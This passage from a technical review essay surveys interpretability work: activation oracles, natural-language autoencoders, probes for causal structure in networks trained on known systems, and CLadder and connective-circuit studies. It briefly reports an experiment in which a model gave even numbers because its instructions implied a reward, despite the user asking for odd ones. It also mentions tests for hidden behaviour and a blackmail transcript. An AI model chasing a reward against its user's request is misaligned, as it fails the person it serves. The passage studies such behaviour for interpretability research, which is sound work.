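That last result could also occur without any intermediate step. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model could combine a general direction for French things with one for capital cities and arrive at Paris without identifying France. Exchanging "France" would still change the answer, because its direction overlaps with the one for French things. Nanda suspects that the facts used for Qwen were simple enough for this to happen. In Claude, exchanging the intermediate concept in the middle layers was clearly more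 effective than exchanging the answer, which Nanda takes as evidence against this explanation for Claude.

*J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a negative result on a much smaller and older model. Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied large models and don't know how their findings depend on model size. Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and wrongly list others, and recommends using it to generate hypotheses rather than confirm them.

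### Descriptions in sentences

Several methods use a language model to describe an activation in sentences, because a sentence can express a relation, such as who lent the car to whom. Patchscopes (2024) requires no training. Researchers insert the activation into a second prompt in place of a word, for instance a word the prompt asks the model to describe, and the model continues from there.

Models are much better at describing activations in words when they are trained to do it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned models to answer questions about their own activations. The oracle's prompt contains a question and placeholder tokens, where the researchers insert the activations. These oracles matched or beat the best earlier interpretability methods on tests that involve looking for hidden behaviour in a model. But training them requires questions with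 known answers, so researchers must already know something about what the activations contain. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies how oracles can fail to name particular concepts even when the activations contain them. A negative answer is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent.

A natural-language autoencoder doesn't need known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a short text z about it. The reconstructor receives only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average error:

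loss = ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The verbalizer's reward rises as the rebuilt activation gets closer to the original. The autoencoders for three Claude models explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations, where a perfect reconstruction would explain all of it and always guessing the average activation would explain none.

This loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The verbalizer initially produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained it on Claude's summaries of the text up to the activation's position. They also checked whether the descriptions had become a private code between the two models. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

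Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the model uses the information in a description by editing the description. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet about a carrot, and the description at the end of the first line included a planned rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese in the description, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

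In another experiment, the model's instructions implied that even numbers would earn a reward, and it gave even numbers even though the user asked for odd ones. When the researchers edited the description so that even numbers were penalised, the model gave odd numbers more often. This suggests that the model was using information about the reward, but it doesn't prove that the activation encoded a relation between the reward and even numbers in particular. A general shift from reward towards penalty might have had the same effect.

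### Invented details

Descriptions of activations written in full sentences often contain false statements. For a text about Korean history, the description from the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real historical record that did not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured these errors by having Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from each description and compare them with the text.

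Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were related to the text. Claims that recurred at several token positions were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

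Researchers can carry out this check because they have the text. They have no similar record for checking claims about what a model is planning or suspects, which are the claims they most want to verify. An autoencoder that is fairly reliable about themes in a text may be either more or less reliable about the model's plans.

One way to reduce invention is to keep the reconstructor from adapting to the verbalizer. Gurnee and colleagues do this with an "oracle lens", which describes an activation as a combination of short phrases, each with a fixed direction. In the blackmail transcript, one phrase was "blackmail him by revealing", which expresses more of the relation than "black" does. They expect this design to produce fewer inventions, but it explained only 31 per cent of the variance. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) instead uses one model to turn the activation into text without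 seeing any question, and a second to answer questions using only that text.

Even a true description of a model's activations may reveal only what was in the input text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested this by training one model to reconstruct the input text from activations and having another answer questions from the reconstruction. When the reconstruction used activations from every position in a layer, the answers were as accurate as those of a verbalizer trained to answer the questions directly. High scores on such questions can therefore come from recovering the text.

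*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test that avoids this problem. It uses versions of a model trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Three versions with different secret words received the same text, and the verbalizer, which had been trained only on the original model, gave a different answer for each. Since the text was the same, the differences must have come from the activations.

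*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports another case in which descriptions were more useful than the text. Qwen3-8B had to guess hidden attributes, such as the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. It guessed better from descriptions of four to eight of its activations than from the essay, for almost all of the 32 ways of asking. In a forum comment, Viswanath reports a test in which the researcher added a known concept to the activations of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. An autoencoder identified concepts added either inside or outside the J-space, and gave no false positives in four control conditions.

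These tests concern single words and attributes. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing relations by using activations that combine the parts of an analogy, such as king minus man plus woman. The descriptions mostly named the analogy's target, here "queen", and rarely the subtracted word. But this kind of arithmetic doesn't represent separate roles, such as lender and borrower.

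A verbalizer is a language model, so it can guess a likely relation when the activation contains only the separate concepts. Given "surgeon", "patient" and "operate", it would probably write that the surgeon operated on the patient. To test whether it reads the roles from the activation, researchers would have to use sentences such as "the patient operated on the surgeon" and check that the description keeps the roles in the sentence, even though they are less likely. They could then swap the roles in the description, convert both versions back into activations, add the difference to the model's activation, and see whether the model now names the other person as the one who operated.

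## Causal structure in models trained on known systems

Researchers who look for causal concepts in a chatbot don't know exactly what they should find. Nobody has the equations that link frost to crop damage, for example, and the answer to any question the researchers ask may have been in the model's training data. Some researchers therefore train small networks on data from systems they have defined themselves, usually with a structural causal model (SCM), which has an equation for how each variable depends on its direct causes.

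### A three-variable example

Let C be how cold a night is, F the frost on a field and D the damage to the crop, each measured relative to its average:

C = U₁

F = C + U₂

D = F + 2C + U₃

The U terms stand for outside influences such as wind and pests. They are independent, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Cold harms the crop directly and also causes frost, which does further harm. Each equation works in one direction only, from the causes on the right to the effect on the left.

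Suppose a farmer observes that F is 2. C and U₂ vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of the frost, and the best estimate of C is 1. The expected damage is 2 + 2 × 1 = 4.

Now suppose a researcher intervenes by chilling the leaves until F is 2, whatever the weather. This replaces the equation for frost with F = 2. The frost is no longer evidence of how cold the night was, and the cold still averages 0, so the expected damage is 2 + 0 = 2. This is half the damage expected when the farmer observed the same amount of frost, because that frost was also a sign of a cold night.

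A counterfactual concerns one particular night. If C was 1, F was 2 and D was 5, we can ask what the damage would have been had a cover kept F at 0. We first use the equations to recover the outside influences, which gives U₃ = 5 − 2 − 2 = 1. We then set F to 0 and keep everything else about that night, so D = 0 + 2 + 1 = 3. The cover would have prevented two of the five units of damage.

A network trained only on frost and damage data could predict one from the other accurately without learning these equations. The rule "D is twice F plus noise" fits the same data if the noise has a variance of 3, but it gives an expected damage of 4 when someone sets the frost to 2. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned the causal structure. With a known system, researchers can compute the right answer to all three kinds of question, keep chosen questions out of the training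 data, and work out how the answers should change if one equation changes.

### Learning 59,049 systems from text

Judea Pearl argued in 2018 that networks trained on prediction can master only association, the lowest rung of his ladder of causation. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, object that a network can be trained on descriptions of interventions without performing any. For example, *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* describes Alice eating a cake to see whether it will change her size. They tested whether a transformer could learn causal structure from text that describes interventions in a simple artificial language.

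Their systems have four variables, each with the equation:

Vⱼ = Uⱼ + wⱼⱼ + the sum of wᵢⱼVᵢ over all i smaller than j

The weight w₁₂ is the direct effect of V₁ on V₂, and a weight with a repeated subscript, such as w₁₁, is a constant. Each system has ten weights, each −1, 0 or 1, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 systems. Every system has a four-letter name.

The network is a 12-layer transformer trained only to predict the next token in two types of text. A data string names a system, sets at most two variables to random values and lists the resulting noisy values of all four variables. An inference string gives one or two observations and up to two interventions, followed by the exact mean and standard deviation of each variable's counterfactual value. Neither type states the equations. The network saw about 3,000 data strings per system during training.

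For 1,000 randomly chosen systems, Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained the network on data strings but no inference strings. When they tested it on counterfactual questions about these systems, its average error was 0.016, compared with 2.237 for a baseline that always gives the same typical answer. Its error on the other systems was 0.017. The numbers in the strings have only one decimal place, so errors of this size are negligible. The network can't have memorised the answers for the 1,000 systems, because those answers weren't in its training data, so it must have combined what it learned about each system from the data strings with a way of answering counterfactual questions that it learned from other systems.

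To find out whether the network represents the equations, the researchers trained linear probes on the activation at the last letter of the name. They used 57,049 systems to train the probes and 1,000 others to test them, so a probe could not score well by memorising names, the problem that control tasks were designed to detect. Guessing gives 33 per cent. These are the accuracies for four of the ten weights, in per cent:

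| Weight | Layer 3 | Layer 7 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁₁, the constant for V₁ | 49 | 100 | 96 |
| w₁₂, the effect of V₁ on V₂ | 40 | 76 | 72 |
| w₁₄, the effect of V₁ on V₄ | 35 | 45 | 64 |
| w₄₄, the constant for V₄ | 34 | 50 | 46 |

The score for w₄₄ never exceeds 50 per cent, yet a network that had this constant wrong would usually miss V₄ by at least 1. Since the network's answers are almost exact, it must have the information in some form that the linear probe doesn't detect. It may store the constant nonlinearly, or compute it at a later token. Butkus (2025) reports in a Bluesky thread that MLP probes can also read the weights. Their success is weaker evidence of the form in which the network uses a weight, since an MLP can do part of the decoding itself.

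The researchers then edited the network's representation of a system in which w₁₂ is 0. They observed V₁ and V₄, set V₃ to 0.9, and adjusted the layer-3 activation until the probe's output for w₁₂ changed from 0 to 1. If the network now represents an effect of V₁ on V₂, its answers for V₁ and V₃ should stay the same, because one was observed and the other was set. Its answers for V₂ and anything that depends on V₂ should change to the values computed from the edited equations. The network's answers matched these predictions.

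This result is much better evidence than a probe score that the model uses the encoded information. When Lepori and colleagues edited activations in a similar way, they changed the probe's reading as intended but almost never got the predicted output from the model. However, the edit's success at layer 3 is surprising, because the linear probe for w₁₂ was only 40 per cent accurate there. Experiments on Othello models show a similar mismatch, with probes most accurate in later layers and edits most effective in earlier ones. Early edits may work better because more of the network has yet to use the activation.

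The representation is structured in one sense, since the researchers changed a particular link and got the consequences of that change. But in these systems a lower-numbered variable never depends on a higher-numbered one, so the network had to learn whether V₁ affects V₂ and with which sign, but not which of the two is the cause. The 1,000 systems without inference strings come from the same family as the rest, so the experiment doesn't test whether the network could handle five variables or nonlinear equations.

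### Hidden states and hidden causes

Other experiments look for the values of a system's variables instead of its equations. In one, a language model trains on programs that steer a simulated robot around a grid with commands such as "move" and "turn left". The training text doesn't give the robot's position at each step, but that position determines which command makes sense next. Latent causal probing treats the position as a hidden variable in the SCM that produced the text, and tests whether the model represents it.

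Because the researchers know the rules, they can also measure how much of the probe's accuracy comes from its own computation. They change the meaning of the commands, for instance so that "turn left" moves the robot forward, and train a new probe to predict positions under the changed rules. A probe that only calculated positions from the commands should be about equally accurate under either set of rules. If the original probe is more accurate, the extra accuracy must come from the language model.

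The board in Othello is a hidden variable too, since the model sees only a list of moves. *MetaOthello* (2026) trains models on games with different rules and edits their boards by adding a probe's direction for a square to the activations at every layer:

h → h + γw

Here w is the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on that square, and γ sets the size of the change. Directions learned from one version of the game changed the model's moves in another version almost as well as directions learned from that version, even where the two sets of directions were only moderately similar. The model therefore uses this representation of the board, which is fairly general. The representation records which pieces are where, but the experiment doesn't show how the model represents the rule that placing one piece turns others over.

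A correct counterfactual answer can also require less than it seems to. Researchers have trained small transformers on pairs of numbers that follow y = βx + u, and asked what y would have been in one of the pairs if x had been different. The answer is:

new y = old y + β(new x − old x)

The outside influence u cancels, so the network never has to infer it. For the frost example, this gives 5 + 1 × (0 − 2) = 3, the same answer as before. A network that adjusts the old outcome this way has still learned something about the effect of x, but it doesn't need to separately represent what else happened that night. Hidden influences matter more when they affect several variables. For example, cold affects both frost and damage, and it is hidden when the data include only those two. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) studies networks that have to infer such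 shared influences.

### A network trained on synthetic tables

TabPFN is a transformer that predicts missing entries in tables, such as whether a patient has a disease given their test results. Its developers trained it on artificial tables generated by structural causal models (SCMs), so researchers can compare what it represents with the true causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

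*Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) trains a decoder to predict the causal graph from TabPFN's activations. The decoder performed nearly as well as AVICI, a network built specifically to find causal graphs, and better than statistical methods. Activations from layers 4 to 6 worked best. Damaging TabPFN's weights reduced both its predictive accuracy and the decoder's success, which suggests that training on prediction produced the causal information. However, as a trained probe, the decoder may do some of the causal discovery itself.

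*Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026) instead measures, for each layer of TabPFN, whether the column to be predicted attends more to its direct causes than to other columns. The AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, jumps at layer 4 and reaches about 0.9 in late layers. In the version of TabPFN that predicts numbers, the AUROC at layer 1 is 0.185, so attention there systematically favours columns that are not direct causes.

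A column's causes usually predict it well, so training a network only for prediction would encourage it to attend to them anyway. Links among the other columns are a harder test because the network doesn't have to predict those columns. For these links, the causal signal appeared only when the researchers combined attention heads.

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) adds interventions on a later version of the model. On two artificial datasets, removing one attention head damaged the predictions far more than removing any other, although the layer where this head mattered most differed between the datasets. This shows which heads the model uses for its predictions. To show that it uses a causal graph, researchers would need to make an edit like Butkus and Kriegeskorte's, removing one arrow and comparing the new prediction with the one the altered graph implies.

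### Reading a causal graph from attention

Some researchers interpret attention itself as a causal model. The idea is easiest to follow if we rewrite the frost equations so that only outside influences remain on the right:

C = U₁

F = U₁ + U₂

D = 3U₁ + U₂ + U₃

Each variable is now a weighted sum of its own outside influence and the outside influences on its causes. An attention head's output is also a weighted sum, of values from the current and earlier tokens. *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers* (2023) uses this similarity to derive a causal graph for a single input text, with the tokens as variables. The procedure links two tokens if they stay correlated no matter which other tokens are held fixed.

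The method needs assumptions to infer causes from correlations. One is that once we know a variable's direct causes, earlier variables tell us nothing more about it. Another is that separate effects never cancel exactly. If frost harmed a crop directly but also killed pests that would have done the same amount of harm, frost and damage would be uncorrelated and the method would miss the link.

In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, Yehezkel Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025) applied this reading to models trained on real games of Othello and chess. They tested the models on sequences of random legal moves, which look quite unlike games played to win. For each sequence, they derived a graph from the attention weights and scored how clearly the weights determined it. The models were more likely to output a legal move when this score was high.

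That result is an association between two properties of the same run. A sequence that resembles the training games could lead to both orderly attention and a legal move, without the model using the graph to choose the move. The test also did not compare the graphs with a known correct one. To show that the model uses the graph, researchers would have to change the attention weights that define one link and predict which move the model would then make.

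*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) makes a broader claim about transformers that forecast time series. It argues that, under certain conditions, the trained network's gradients identify each variable's direct causes. These gradients measure how much a forecast changes when an input changes slightly. They agreed with the effects of changing the inputs, more closely for linear systems than for nonlinear ones.

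But changing an input tests what the forecast depends on, which may differ from what the outcome depends on. In the network whose data include frost and damage but not cold, raising the frost input by 1 raises the forecast of damage by 2, although an extra unit of frost adds only 1 to the actual damage. The theory's conditions therefore matter a great deal, especially the requirement that the data include every common cause.

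In *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph*, Math and Lienhart run a separate test on a trained model's predicted probabilities to find which events depend on which, for instance in a log of vehicle faults. The method only requires the model to predict well. The resulting graph describes the data, and the network may have no internal representation of it.

### When better controls removed the effect

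Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*, started from promising results of their own and ended up rejecting them. They had trained networks to predict the next step of several time series at once. One matrix, W_in, takes the variables into a small hidden layer, and another, W_out, turns the result into predictions. They multiplied the two and ignored the signs:

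S = |W_out W_in|

If frost has a weight of 2 into a hidden unit, and that unit has a weight of 0.5 to damage, this path adds 1 to the entry for frost and damage. The researchers interpreted a large entry as a causal link. In early tests with Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, this method recovered the links of artificial systems well. Adding data from interventions seemed to widen its lead over lasso, a standard form of linear regression that sets most links to zero. The lead was statistically significant in all twelve setups tested (p < 0.00001).

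The researchers then compared Mamba with simpler models of the same size. A linear network recovered the links at least as well as Mamba on all six artificial datasets. On one chaotic system with three variables, its AUROC was 0.94 and Mamba's was 0.52. Mamba had apparently been doing a linear regression with more parameters than necessary. Lasso did even better than the linear network once the researchers tuned it properly. The network beat the best regression method in only 6 of 48 comparisons of recovered graphs, and its predictions were never more accurate.

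Part of the apparent benefit of interventions came from having more data. Adding the data with interventions to the original data gave the network more examples to learn from. When Lade and colleagues compared the combined dataset with an equally large one without interventions, about 60 per cent of the advantage disappeared.

The researchers had also intervened in an unusual way. They replaced a variable with fresh random noise at every step, rather than holding it at a fixed value as in the example where the frost was set to 2. This noise was impossible to predict, and it ruined some of Lasso's equations because Lasso fits a separate one for each variable. The network was less affected because it shares its output weights among variables. With interventions that held a variable constant, the network's lead was significant in only 3 of the 12 setups and averaged 0.002.

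The remaining effect was not specific to neural networks. It also appeared with the Granger test, a statistical method from the 1960s that checks whether one variable's past helps predict another. With 30 variables, the test gained 0.095 from the random interventions, more than the network gained in any setup. Lade and colleagues point out that more runs would not have revealed any of these problems. They had increased the number from 5 to 20, which only made them more certain of a misleading comparison.

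Tests on real data had a further problem, because researchers have to decide which links count as correct. On climate records, the Granger test ranked first of six methods when the list of correct links included two between El Niño and the Southern Oscillation Index. Those two quantities measure the same phenomenon with opposite signs, so neither causes the other. After the researchers removed those links, the Granger test came last and Mamba first. On Lorenz-96, an artificial weather-like system whose links are known exactly, Mamba scored 0.722 and the Granger test 0.979.

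These results count against reading causal graphs from the weights of any network that predicts well. They are compatible with the findings of Butkus and Kriegeskorte, whose network was trained on text that explicitly marked interventions and then answered new counterfactual questions almost perfectly. Their edit also tested a representation in the network's activations, while Lade and colleagues did not test whether their networks could use the links to answer questions.

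### From known systems to ordinary text

Butkus and Kriegeskorte's experiment refutes the strong claim that training on next-token prediction can't produce a causal model. It doesn't show how often such training produces one, and Butkus lists real language models and more complex systems among the open questions. Their training text was far more helpful than ordinary writing because it labelled each value as observed or set, used the same four variables throughout and gave thousands of examples of every system. By contrast, a news report that crops failed after a frost usually leaves the reader to work out whether the frost caused the failure.

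*Models with a Cause* proves that, under standard assumptions, existing algorithms can recover a unique causal model of how tokens depend on earlier tokens, but says it is unclear whether language models have what they need to learn one. Even a perfect graph would describe how a text continues, not what happens in the world. In "the crop died because of the frost", the effect comes first, so "frost" depends on "died" in the graph, although the frost killed the crop.

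A large model can also answer many causal questions from memory. Its training data includes the facts that frost kills crops and that covers protect them, so it could repeat both without deriving one from the other. Researchers can regain some of the advantages of a known system by inventing one in the prompt, with made-up names and stated rules. They can then compute the correct answers, including those the model should give after they edit a single link inside it.

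## Cause and effect in pretrained language models

A model that can answer questions about frost and crops from memory may answer all causal questions that way. Zečević, Willig and colleagues argue in *Causal Parrots* (2023) that language models only repeat causal statements from their training data.

Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only if the answer was in its training data and repeating it keeps the training error low. Their example is that temperature falls with altitude. Scientists can measure both in many places and work out which affects the other, but a model trained on Wikipedia needs only a sentence that reports the conclusion. Observations alone generally can't settle what causes what, but texts contain conclusions that people have drawn from experiments.

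To prove this, they would have to find the relevant statements in the training data, which they consider barely feasible. They instead tested how well models from 2020 to 2023 answered causal questions. Some questions stated that X causes Y and Y causes Z, and asked whether X causes Z. When these questions used invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong", GPT-3 answered none of six correctly and GPT-4 answered all six. GPT-4 is unlikely to have read any facts about Quab. But the questions require only a rule for using the word "causes", and the same rule works for "is heavier than", so correct answers alone can't settle whether a model has a causal concept.

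### What a model can learn from text

In *Words as Difference Makers*, Pietsch (2026) argues that training on text can teach a model causal structure. People find out which switch controls a lamp by flipping one switch at a time, and according to Pietsch, training does something similar with words. Suppose the training data contains translations of "dog" as "Hund" in German and "chien" in French, and of "cat" as "Katze" in German. A model that ignores either the language or the animal will get at least one of these wrong, which increases its loss.

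Training should also stop a model from relying on misleading cues. If rain always makes the street wet, and raincoats go with wet streets only 95 per cent of the time, a model that uses raincoats to predict wet streets will make errors it could avoid by using rain.

This works only if the text mentions the rain. In the earlier frost example, where the data omit the cold, frost predicts twice as much damage as it causes, and training rewards that prediction. Training to reduce prediction error also doesn't favor causes over effects. If the street is wet whenever it rains and dry otherwise, a wet street predicts rain as well as rain predicts a wet street.

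Pietsch also derives what the usual training loss rewards. Suppose a certain word comes next in a share y of N similar cases, and the model gives it the probability x:

loss = −N y ln x − N(1 − y) ln(1 − x)

The loss is lowest when the probability the model gives a word equals how often that word follows the preceding text in the training data. The model therefore learns this frequency, whatever the reason for it. Pietsch accepts that the method works the same way for causal, grammatical and definitional links. The argument gives a reason to expect models to learn more than isolated statements, but they could do so without representing causes differently from other regularities.

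### Questions that contradict common sense

CLadder, a 2023 benchmark of about 10,000 questions, makes it harder for a model to succeed by repeating facts. As *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) explains, each item starts with a causal graph of yes-or-no variables. A program computes the answer to a question about the graph, and a template turns the item into ordinary language. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that the prompt states the graph and the probabilities, so CLadder tests reasoning from given facts. Some items contradict common sense, such as one set in a world where smoking prevents lung cancer.

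Ding and Zhang gave 80 such items to nine models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models' yes-or-no answers were correct 35 to 53 per cent of the time. A linear probe on the last-token activation scored at least 96.9 per cent for every model. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the answer the evidence supports but fail to express it, a failure they call "Causal Tongue-Tie".

However, the two scores appear to measure different things. The probe was trained on 80 commonsense questions and their 80 reversals, such as "Does smoking cause lung cancer?" and "Does lung cancer cause smoking?". Its reported accuracies, such as 99.4 per cent, are out of 160, so they count both versions. The models' answers are scored out of 80, against CLadder's yes-or-no labels. The probe seems to distinguish forward questions from reversed ones, while the model has to answer yes or no.

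In a story where smoking prevents lung cancer, the causal link still runs from smoking to cancer. A probe for the direction of the link should therefore give the same output for this story as for one that fits common sense. That would explain why, in Qwen2.5-7B, a probe trained on commonsense items scored 96.9 per cent on items that contradict common sense, and a probe trained on the contradictory items scored 97.5 per cent on the commonsense ones. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their labels are partly confounded with the format of the question.

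It would be fairer to compare the probe with the model's answers to a question about direction. Qwen2.5-7B chose correctly between an arrow from cause to effect and the reverse arrow 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 26.3 per cent when asked whether one thing caused the other. So the model can output the direction that the probe detects. A preference for option A could have raised the arrow score, because the correct arrow was option A. But when option A was "Yes, c causes e", the model chose it less than 40 per cent of the time.

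### What the controls exclude

Ding and Zhang first ran a control task in which each cause-effect pair had a random label, which the question and its reversal shared. Probes averaged 64 to 69 per cent on it, far below their accuracy on the real task, so memorising pairs can't explain the result.

The tests also varied the causal vocabulary. A probe on Qwen2.5-14B accepted all 20 direct causal links described without causal verbs and rejected all 20 claims that "a causes b" that contradicted the stated evidence. But in an early version of the test, it also accepted all 20 stories in which a third factor caused both a and b.

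A stricter test used six kinds of story, with 24 examples of each. Two kinds gave the same observed probabilities and differed only in the effects of interventions. In the frost example, protecting the field from frost might save the crop in one story and make no difference in the other, where the cold does all the damage. The probe was right on every example.

The model's own answers were also right on every example, so these stories show no gap between the probe's output and the model's. The probes also used the final layer of Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral 7B, where a model about to answer correctly must have "yes" or "no" available. They may have detected this answer rather than the causal link behind it. To tell which, researchers could ask both "Does a affect b?" and "Is b unaffected by a?" about the same story. A probe's output should stay the same for both questions if it detects the link,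 and switch if it detects the answer.

### New subjects and new wordings

The direction was easier to decode for new subjects than for new wordings. Ding and Zhang trained a probe on CLadder's commonsense questions and tested it on CounterBench, a benchmark with invented names. Accuracy at layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B was 84.4 per cent on direct links and 91.3 per cent on indirect ones, compared with 50.6 and 60.6 per cent at layer 16. They chose layer 24 after seeing these test results, so its scores are probably somewhat too high.

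They also rewrote the CLadder questions in five ways, including in the passive voice and in Chinese. Probes trained and tested on the same version all scored above 96 per cent, but they averaged 67.2 per cent on the other versions. A probe trained on the original wording scored 83.8 per cent on the passive version. This is evidence against the simplest shortcut, detecting what the question names first, because passive questions normally name the effect first. But the probe trained on passive questions scored only 50 per cent on the original wording.

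The probe also failed to generalise across the six kinds of story. When Ding and Zhang trained it without the two kinds that had matched probabilities, it accepted only 2 of the 24 direct links in those stories, although the model still answered all 24 correctly. The probe had learned a rule that didn't apply to the new stories, even though the model had the information it needed.

### Changing the activations

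To test whether Qwen2.5-7B uses the direction, Ding and Zhang measured how much the model's next-word probabilities differed between each of 30 commonsense questions and its reversal. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Deleting the direction from the activations reduced the divergence by 96.3 per cent. Deleting a random direction didn't reduce it, and deleting a direction found in the same way from nonsense stories reduced it by 31.7 per cent.

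This shows that the direction affects the output. But the researchers had chosen it because activations for questions and their reversals differed most along it, and they deleted it in the last layer, just before the unembedding. Deleting it there would make the outputs more alike even if it only encoded a preference for "yes" over "no". They also tried LEACE, which removes everything a linear probe can detect about a label. It reduced the divergence by only 21.6 per cent, so most of the difference in output did not depend on that information.

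Next they moved the activations for the contradictory questions along the direction, to the average value for commonsense questions. Accuracy went from 50.0 to 51.2 per cent. This was a small change to the activations, since the two groups' averages differ by only about half a standard deviation, but a larger one didn't help either. With 80 questions, the experiment could not have detected an improvement of less than about ten percentage points. There is also little reason to expect one, because a direction that separates questions from their reversals doesn't necessarily separate right answers from wrong ones.

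Finally, for the 42 contradictory questions that the model had answered wrongly, they replaced the whole activation at the last token with activations from commonsense questions that it had answered correctly. The model then answered 24 of the 42 correctly (57 per cent), compared with 13 when the activations came from random other questions.

This experiment again patched the last layer, where the activation at the last token alone determines the next word. The patched model therefore gives the answer to the other question, and counts as correct whenever the two questions have the same answer. So these figures aren't evidence that the inserted activations corrected the model's reasoning. A useful test would patch an earlier layer and check whether the model combines the inserted direction with the rest of the original story.

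### "So" and "yet"

In *For What Reason?*, Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026) studied how Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B process words that signal a cause or a contrast. The models had to fill a gap with "able" or "unable". In a sentence such as "She studied hard, so she was ___ to pass the exam", the answer is "able", but if "yet" replaces "so", the answer is "unable". The researchers used ChatGPT to generate 130 examples for training probes, and checked 30 more by hand for testing. Without examples in the prompt, Llama had an F1 score of 0.96 and Mistral 0.80, where 1 is perfect.

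They then patched activations between matching "so" and "yet" sentences. Patching the output of early to middle attention layers at the connective changed the answer. At the last token of the prompt, the same patching worked in somewhat later layers, and replacing a layer's whole output began to flip the answer around layer 15. Patching the MLP layers had little effect. Bhattacharyya and Wein infer that the model processes the connective first, combines it with the rest of the sentence in the middle layers, and then mostly passes the decision on.

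A simpler explanation is that the model combines positive and negative cues. To stop it from relying on the connective alone, Bhattacharyya and Wein included negative verbs and the word "not". The answers follow this pattern:

| First part of the sentence | With "so" | With "yet" |
|---|---|---|
| She studied hard | able | unable |
| She did not study hard | unable | able |
| She broke rules | unable | able |
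| She did not break rules | able | unable |

"Yet", "not" and a negative verb each reverse the answer. The model can count the reversals and choose "able" for an even number and "unable" for an odd number. This requires classifying studying as good and breaking rules as bad, but it doesn't require the information that studying helps people pass exams.

The probe results are consistent with this explanation. Probes on some attention heads around layer 10 could read whether the verb was positive and whether the whole first clause was. At the connective, probes on two heads in layer 3 predicted "able" or "unable" almost perfectly. The exam comes later in the sentence, so the activation at the connective can't represent that studying led to passing, but it can already combine the connective with the tone of the first clause.

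The patching results show that the model uses information carried by the connective, but both explanations predict much the same results. To test for a causal concept, researchers would need sentences in which tone doesn't determine the answer. For example, if a lake froze, people were able to skate on it but unable to sail on it. The sentences about skating and sailing share a first clause and a connective, so the model has to use what it has learned about the effects of ice. Researchers could then patch between "froze" and "thawed" and check whether the answers about skating and sailing change in opposite directions.

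### Circuits for "because" and "so"

Replacing "so" with "because" after a clause can reverse the direction of the causal link. We expect "Bob is hungry, so" to be followed by an effect, such as a trip to the canteen, and "Bob is hungry, because" to be followed by a cause, such as a missed breakfast.

In *Discursive Circuits*, Miao and Kan (2025) included such changes in a study of 13 discourse relations, which are links between parts of a text such as reason, result and contrast. They fine-tuned GPT-2 medium to choose between two continuations, one suited to the original connective and one to its replacement. The model reached about 80 per cent accuracy. They then used attribution patching to rank the connections between the model's components by importance, and restored the top-ranked ones in the run with the replaced connective.

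Restoring about 200 connections (0.2 per cent of the total) recovered around 90 per cent of the full model's preference for the original continuation. Restoring random connections had almost no effect until there were more than a thousand of them. A circuit for completing sentences like the one about Mary and John recovered only about half, so general next-word prediction doesn't explain the whole result.

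But the circuits were not specific to causes, since any two relations shared 80 to 120 of their 200 most important connections. The circuits for reason and result recovered less of the model's preference than most others did, and a broader circuit combining the two did at least as well as the separate ones. Miao and Kan suspect that the separate circuits fitted the details of their examples too closely because these relations were difficult for the model.

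The experiment also changes more than the causal direction. The two continuations describe different events, so the model could use the connective to choose between typical causes and typical effects of hunger. Each relation had five replacement connectives, including ones for contrast, so its circuit reflects several kinds of change at once. "So" can also introduce a conclusion instead of an effect, as in "The lights are on, so someone is home", where the second clause gives the cause of the first.

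The circuits also worked on other texts. Miao and Kan found them using a corpus of newspaper articles and tested them on collections annotated under different theories of discourse. With 200 connections, they performed nearly as well as circuits found using the new texts. Chat messages between players of a board game were the hardest case, where 100 connections recovered only about 50 per cent. This is evidence of a fairly general mechanism for connectives, which a model could have without a general concept of cause.

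### Reversing cause and effect

Most studies that reverse cause and effect have looked only at models' answers. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025) reversed pairs of events and found that models classified about half of the reversed pairs as causal. Some of these answers may be right, because climate change involves feedback. Warming melts ice, for example, and the loss of ice adds to the warming.

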